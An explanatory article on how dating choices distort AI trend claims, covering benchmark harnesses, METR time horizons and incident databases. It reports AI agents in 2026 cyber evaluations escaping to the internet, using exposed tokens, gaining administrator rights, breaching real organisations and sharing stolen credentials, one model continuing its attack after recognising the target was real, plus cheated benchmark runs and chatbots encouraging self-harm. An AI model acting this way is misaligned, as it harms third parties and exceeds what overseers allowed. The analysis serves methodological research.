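Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on a benchmark with a standard harness and, on the same day, 95 per cent with a harness its developer designed for it. If someone plotted an older model's score on the standard harness, followed by the new model's 95 per cent, 35 points of the apparent progress would come from the harness.

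METR's results show a smaller effect of this kind. When METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to another system called Inspect, it ran five models on both with the same tasks:

| Model | Task length with Vivaria | Task length with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
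| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 1.3 times as good as o3 in one column and 2.1 times as good in the other. These estimates have wide margins of error, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two ratios. But METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria, so a trend that starts with Vivaria results and ends with Inspect results could mix progress with the effect of changing software.

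Newer models may also make better use of a good harness or extra computing time. Anterola and colleagues point out that researchers using weak test conditions would then underestimate the newest models, and that they would have to recalculate the past trend if they used conditions that also help older models.

### METR's time horizons

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually work faster than that.

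The models have known release dates, so their order, direction and spacing are settled, but the capability trend still depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the release dates were unchanged. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

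The dated points also fit several theories of growth. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tried four curves on the January data, including one with a constant doubling time, one with steadily accelerating growth and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years in about July 2032 with constant doubling, in about December 2029 with the accelerating quadratic curve, and almost never with the levelling curve.

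One reader objected that METR has data back to 2019, which might rule out some of these curves. The author then fitted them to all the data and again found little difference in how well they fit, although the longer series has a visible bend that no single smooth curve fits well. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding of an acceleration, because the data can show that growth sped up in about 2024 while providing little evidence about which curve it has followed since.

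One of the main researchers behind METR's original study, writing for METR, warns against reading too much into single values. He gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the earlier tasks, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and says he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. The results also depend on how METR averages human times, since an ordinary average would make them about 25 per cent longer than the geometric mean it uses.

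He still stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months. The horizons run from seconds to hours, so the slope barely changes whether GPT-2's was half a second or three seconds. This is a good defence of the long-run average but a weaker one of the recent pace, because METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. If those estimates are systematically wrong, the error mostly affects the newest models.

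The newest values are the least reliable. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also says its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and at that point the list had no values for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The scoring of cheated runs can also affect results. METR's reviewers check runs in which a model may have cheated, and change the scores where necessary. If a model's horizon were 11 hours with cheated runs counted as failures and 264 hours with them counted as successes, the scoring rule alone would produce a 24-fold difference. That is equivalent to about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

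### Repeating the analysis with other choices

When several dates, sets of models and scoring rules are reasonable, researchers can run the analysis with all of them:

1. State the claim and the result that would contradict it.
2. Before looking at the results, list every date, subset and scoring rule that someone could defend.
3. Run every combination. Three kinds of date, three subsets and two scoring rules make 18 analyses.
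4. Report all of them, and say which choices change the conclusion.

Epoch AI did much of this in its study of acceleration. It compared eight curves on each measure and chose the data points in four ways, such as taking only record-setters or all the main numbered releases from three companies. One of the four filled in values between releases, so that a company couldn't appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often. For the first two ways of choosing points, Epoch AI also calculated prediction errors by two methods. The main conclusions held for all four ways of choosing points. But Epoch AI always used release dates, so we can't tell from the study whether internal dates would give the same result.

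Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time, and got slopes mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the original interval. They also compared benchmarks that leading companies report with ones those companies don't, in case the companies were training their models to do well on the reported ones. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress and could easily be chance.

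A rough check on Epoch AI's list is to take the first and last model in several series and calculate the yearly gain:

| Series | First and last model | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 5 | 15.8 |
| Record-setters since September 2024 | o1-mini, Claude Fable 5 | 14.9 |
| OpenAI's main models | o1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.8 |
| Google's Pro models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2 |
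| DeepSeek's main models | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 9.9 |

Two models are too few to estimate a slope precisely, and the series cover different periods. But every series rises by about 10 points a year or more, so the claim that models have improved doesn't depend on choosing record-setters, though the claim that they improve by 14 points a year does.

The 18 analyses use mostly the same scores, so their agreement doesn't amount to 18 independent pieces of evidence. If benchmark questions had leaked into the training data, for example, all 18 could be wrong.

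When the analyses disagree, researchers should choose the one that fits the question they want to answer. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a long task should count cheating as failure, because a model that cheats hasn't completed the task. A forecaster who picked whichever scoring rule put the model closest to the expected curve would repeat the mistake of a laboratory that keeps only the radiocarbon dates it expected.

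## Reports of AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. An AI model can have separate dates for internal use and public release, but an incident can have five or more dates. Researchers use incident databases to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous, and the answer can depend on which date they use.

An incident may have several dates: when it occurred, when someone discovered it, when those responsible notified the people affected or the authorities, when someone published an account, and when an editor added it to a database. These dates can be far apart. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, give the example of a major breach at the hotel company Marriott that occurred in 2014 but was not reported until 2018.

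### Four incidents in two orders

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in tests of hacking skill had reached the internet and broken into real systems. Their accounts give dates for four incidents:

| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Notice given | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
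| OpenAI's agents build an internet relay using other people's Hugging Face accounts | 26 May | Not dated | Not dated | By 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents take control of an internal software store | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July, to the store's developer | By 26 August |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | 16 July |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and PBS also reported the April date. The other rows come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had presented some details on 5 August, so parts of the May and June incidents may have become public before the report.

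Of these incidents, the one at Hugging Face was reported first but began last. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later and announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The public therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

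News stories followed the order in which companies disclosed the incidents. Nolan (2026) introduced Anthropic as the second major AI company that month to disclose such hacks. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) described "back-to-back incidents" that added to long-standing warnings about AI. These descriptions of the disclosures are accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the breaches themselves happened in a sudden wave in July, or that Anthropic's models had copied the attack on Hugging Face.

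The April breaches can't have been copied from an attack in July. The dates don't rule out copying for every Anthropic breach, though, because Anthropic dates only the earliest ones, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a database entry dated 1 September, places the breaches between April and July. A simpler explanation, based on Anthropic's records, is that a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet.

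Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had announced its own incident, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The law firm Lowenstein warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". These two disclosures are even weaker evidence of a sudden wave than two unrelated ones would be, because the first prompted the search that led to the second.

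Ordering the incidents by when they began suggests instead that the attacks became more sophisticated. Anthropic's models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. In May, OpenAI's agents used access tokens that people had left exposed online, in June they exploited a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights, and in July they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Four unrelated incidents would rarely fall in this order by chance. But OpenAI published the May and June incidents as part of the background to the July attack, and investigators who look for the lead-up to a serious event tend to find smaller ones before it. Anthropic's undated breaches could also fall anywhere in the sequence.

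The starting date of the Hugging Face incident depends on what counts as part of it. OpenAI's closing table of events begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the software store. If the incident began then, we can't tell whether it started before or after Anthropic's first breach, which is dated only to April.

Anthropic also compared its three models by age. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautiously describes this pattern as consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. Anthropic knows the models' ages independently of their behaviour, but three models would fall into the predicted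 order by chance one time in six, and each had a different task.

### How a delay can look like a trend

Suppose 20 incidents happen every month, and half of them reach a database within six months. The database will currently show only 10 incidents for the month six months ago. Dividing 10 by 0.5 restores the true number, 20. With some invented percentages for other months, the database would look like this:

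| How long ago the month was | Share reported so far | Incidents shown | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 95% | 19 | 20 |
| 12 months | 75% | 15 | 20 |
| 6 months | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 3 months | 30% | 6 | 20 |
| 1 month | 10% | 2 | 20 |

A chart of the uncorrected numbers by occurrence date would show incidents falling from 19 to 2 a month, although nothing has changed.

A chart by report date could show the opposite, a steep rise, even though the danger is constant. Suppose the database opened two years ago and accepts only incidents that have happened since then. The monthly number of reports rises from about 2 after one month to 10 after six months and 19 after two years, because late reports of older incidents have begun to arrive.

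Dividing a month's count by the share of incidents usually reported within six months corrects for late reports only if that share is stable. Suppose 20 incidents occur every month and half have usually been reported within six months. If reporting slows and only 40 per cent appear in that time, the database will show 8, and dividing by 0.5 will give 16, a false decline. If reporting speeds up and 70 per cent appear, the database will show 14, and the same correction will give 28, a false rise.

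Correcting the counts also magnifies random variation. If the number of incidents reported within six months varies randomly around 10, it typically deviates by about 3, which becomes about 6 after dividing by 0.5. For the most recent month, a typical deviation of 1.4 becomes 14, so we can learn very little from the corrected figure of 20.

### Cyber incidents that seemed to decline

Sangari and Dallal applied this kind of correction to a database of cyber incidents in the United States. They divided the number reported for each month by the share they expected to have been reported by then.

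Estimating that share is difficult because a recent incident is in the database only if someone reported it quickly. If half of all incidents become known immediately and half after two years, a database of last year's incidents will contain only the first half and show only short delays. Sangari and Dallal therefore started with the longest delays, which can be observed only for old incidents, and worked towards the shortest, allowing at each step for incidents that nobody had reported yet.

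The delays fell into a fast group, with about 8 to 18 per cent of incidents, and a much slower one. The average delay in the fast group rose from less than 60 days before early 2016 to about 140 days in early 2018. Because the delays changed over time, Sangari and Dallal estimated the pattern separately for overlapping two-year periods.

The uncorrected incident counts fell after 2016, while the corrected ones rose. Sangari and Dallal tested the method by predicting how many incidents the database would contain a year later. Their predictions from 2017 were too low for recent months, and those from 2018 were mostly too high. The rise is plausible and agrees with insurers' reports, but these errors make its size uncertain.

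Many incidents had an occurrence date of 1 January, probably because only the year was known. Sangari and Dallal spread these incidents across the year in their charts and left them out when they developed the method. They also had to leave out incidents with no occurrence date.

### Self-driving cars in the news and in official records

For self-driving cars in California, researchers can compare a database built from news stories with one built from compulsory reports. Companies that test them on public roads there must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They must also report how many miles their cars drive.

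Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, using the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports. The database contained 75 incidents with self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025, with a mean reporting delay of 170 days. The delay curve they fitted has a median of about 17 days, so most reports came fairly quickly and a few very late ones raised the mean.

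From January 2019, the news database contained zero to four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Shifting the news series by two months to allow for delay raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. Delay alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. Part of it must come from coverage, because the news database includes incidents outside California and leaves out most minor collisions. The paper also gives the length of the period as 85 months, but its dates span only 74, so the comparison needs checking.

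In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell almost to zero, but its count in a database of incidents reported in the news rose because the suspension attracted coverage. Someone who had only the news database could have concluded that the suspension made the roads more dangerous.

Incidents increased by about 44 per cent every 37 months when counted by occurrence date, but declined when counted by report date. Abraham and colleagues think the increase probably reflects wider use of the cars and better reporting. Their significance tests conflict. One gives the increase a p-value of 0.007, but another gives a slope of about the same size, over the same months, a p-value of 0.775. They attribute the difference to how the tests scale time, but rescaling time can't change a p-value.

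From December 2020 to November 2024, 39 incidents occurred over 23.4 million recorded miles, or about 1.7 per million miles. The rate fell slightly over this period, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

### A life cycle built into the model

Abraham and colleagues wanted to use these reports to identify where a type of harm was in its development. Borrowing from the study of epidemics, they proposed six phases:

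1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated
4. Endemic and unmitigated
5. Endemic and mitigated
6. Rare and mitigated

The proposed model gives the probability of moving from each phase to the others. Harms in early phases can only stay where they are or advance, while those in late phases can also go back. This assumes an order, much like Morgan's stages of society, but a less rigid one because some harms can go back.

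In an example with invented probabilities, Abraham and colleagues give a harm in the "rare" phase a 65 per cent chance of staying there over one forecast period. The chance of staying for six periods in a row is 0.65 to the sixth power, or about 8 per cent. The model lets harms leave the phase only by advancing, so the other 92 per cent must advance. A forecast that most rare harms will advance is therefore not evidence that harms follow a life cycle.

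The restriction makes sense for the first phase, since a harm that has happened can't go back to never having happened. It makes less sense for a harm that was rare and then disappeared because a company withdrew the product.

Abraham and colleagues classified the car incidents using separate rules that don't require phases to follow one another. From 2019 onwards, the rules still placed 54 per cent of months in the first phase, years after the first incidents, because the news database contained no incidents for those months. The classifications moved back and forth between phases, which they describe as cycles of crisis and recovery. But they found that the monthly counts varied about as much as they would if incidents happened independently and at random. Random variation can also produce apparent cycles, so the evidence for real ones is weak.

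The names of the phases can also imply a history that nobody has observed. Under the rules, a low number that isn't rising counts as "rare and mitigated", even if nobody has acted to reduce the harm. No month of car incidents received this label, because even one incident made a month worse than average.

The rules classified deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) as "endemic and mitigated" for the months since March 2022. Abraham and colleagues changed this to "unmitigated" because they saw no evidence that any intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level. The correction was reasonable but depended on information from outside the series. They also chose a method for detecting lasting shifts because they thought the deepfake series contained an irreversible one. Risk remained high for 43 months, which supports a lasting change but can't show that it is irreversible.

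Abraham and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They say their results describe patterns of reporting rather than true rates of harm, and warn that other analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently. They haven't validated the number of phases beyond their two case studies, and they conclude that car incidents don't clearly reach the later phases. Their classifications of the two sources of car data agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. They therefore recommend that a panel of experts decide the phase, using the model as one source of information.

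Experts can also introduce assumptions that affect how evidence is ordered. In a demonstration of how a panel might reason, Abraham and colleagues assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect how far the cars drive. This helped them identify when companies expanded or stopped their services. But the resulting history can't be used to test whether the cars became less safe, because it depends on the assumption that this rarely happens.

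### Incidents that never reach a database

Correcting for delay can't recover incidents that nobody ever reports. Suppose 20 incidents happen every month, but the share that newspapers cover rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The number recorded in the database will rise from 2 to 8 a month, even if every story appears on the day of the incident.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found between 1 and 58 reports for each. Counting reports instead of incidents could therefore give one famous case as much weight as 58 cases with one report each. The paper acknowledges that the way people collect incidents heavily affects the statistics. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that news-based databases tend to include too many sudden, dramatic events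 reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms.

This selection makes it hard to test whether AI incidents are getting worse. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. Court cases often begin long after the events, though, and Mengesha and colleagues found two suicides among the database's incidents for 2024. Severity may still be rising, but the dates of the court cases make the deaths seem to have begun later than they did.

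Mengesha and colleagues also tried to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching database entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described many conversations, so the estimated number of conversations rose from 2 to between about 10,000 and 110,000. The 2025 entries included three safety tests and three broader accounts, one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Most of the apparent increase therefore comes from a change in what the entries describe.

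### How to build an incident timeline

Researchers can build an independent timeline of incidents like this:

1. Define where an incident begins and ends. The Hugging Face incident could begin with the first file written to the software store on 20 April, the escape to the internet on 8 July or the breach on 11 July.
2. Record the dates of occurrence, discovery, notice, publication and database entry in separate columns, each with its source. Note how exact each date is, and write "April" if that is all anyone knows.
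3. Use system logs to order events that happened close together.
4. Leave the order undecided where the evidence doesn't settle it.
5. Ask people who don't know the hypothesis to set the order.
6. Test the hypothesis on every order that the evidence allows.

Recording the source of each date helps when accounts disagree. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, while OpenAI gives 17 July. Abraham and colleagues date the Cruise accident to October 2023 in one part of their paper and to January 2023 in another. Accounts also change, so researchers should keep the earlier version of a date when they add a correction. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted.

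Time zones can also change an event's date. In OpenAI's logs, agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when it was still the afternoon of 7 July in San Francisco.

Logs can show the order of events that happened on the same day. On 19 July, according to the logs, OpenAI received a security alert at 12:03, an agent solved its assigned hacking task at 17:34, and staff began to stop the test at 17:37.

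Logs can also provide direct evidence of imitation. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential settings. By 05:04, login details were on a message board that OpenAI's agents shared, and agents in other tests later repeated the technique. Investigators can see how information passed between the agents as well as the order of events, which would be weak evidence of copying on its own.

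Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain the records needed to establish the order of events. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that these databases rely on voluntary or public information, which usually leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. They want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. Developers should store the logs where the agent can't alter them, especially since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the systems they used.

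Even a detailed investigation can cover too short a period. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. Someone who relied only on their analysis would miss the incidents in May and June.

A claim of rising severity may still be testable when the order of incidents is uncertain. One undated Anthropic breach could have happened before the three dated OpenAI incidents, after them, or in either of the two gaps between them. If the claim holds in all four possible orders, the missing date doesn't matter, but if it holds in only some, the claim remains unsettled.

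To keep the theory from influencing the order of incidents, one person can remove company names, model names and descriptions of damage from the evidence. A second person can then order the incidents using only timestamps and other evidence of time, while a third rates their severity from descriptions without dates. They combine the order and the ratings only after both are final. This prevents someone from moving a serious incident later because the theory predicts that severity increases over time, though it works less well for famous incidents, which people may recognise.

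Current rules give outsiders only some of the information they need. According to Mengesha and colleagues, writing in May 2026, the EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. These reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. California's law on frontier AI covers only a few developers and the most serious incidents, such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's law will be similarly narrow when it takes effect in 2027, and neither law requires public disclosure. California's older rule for self-driving cars is more useful for studying trends, because it sets a deadline for reporting each collision and requires the mileage needed to calculate a rate.
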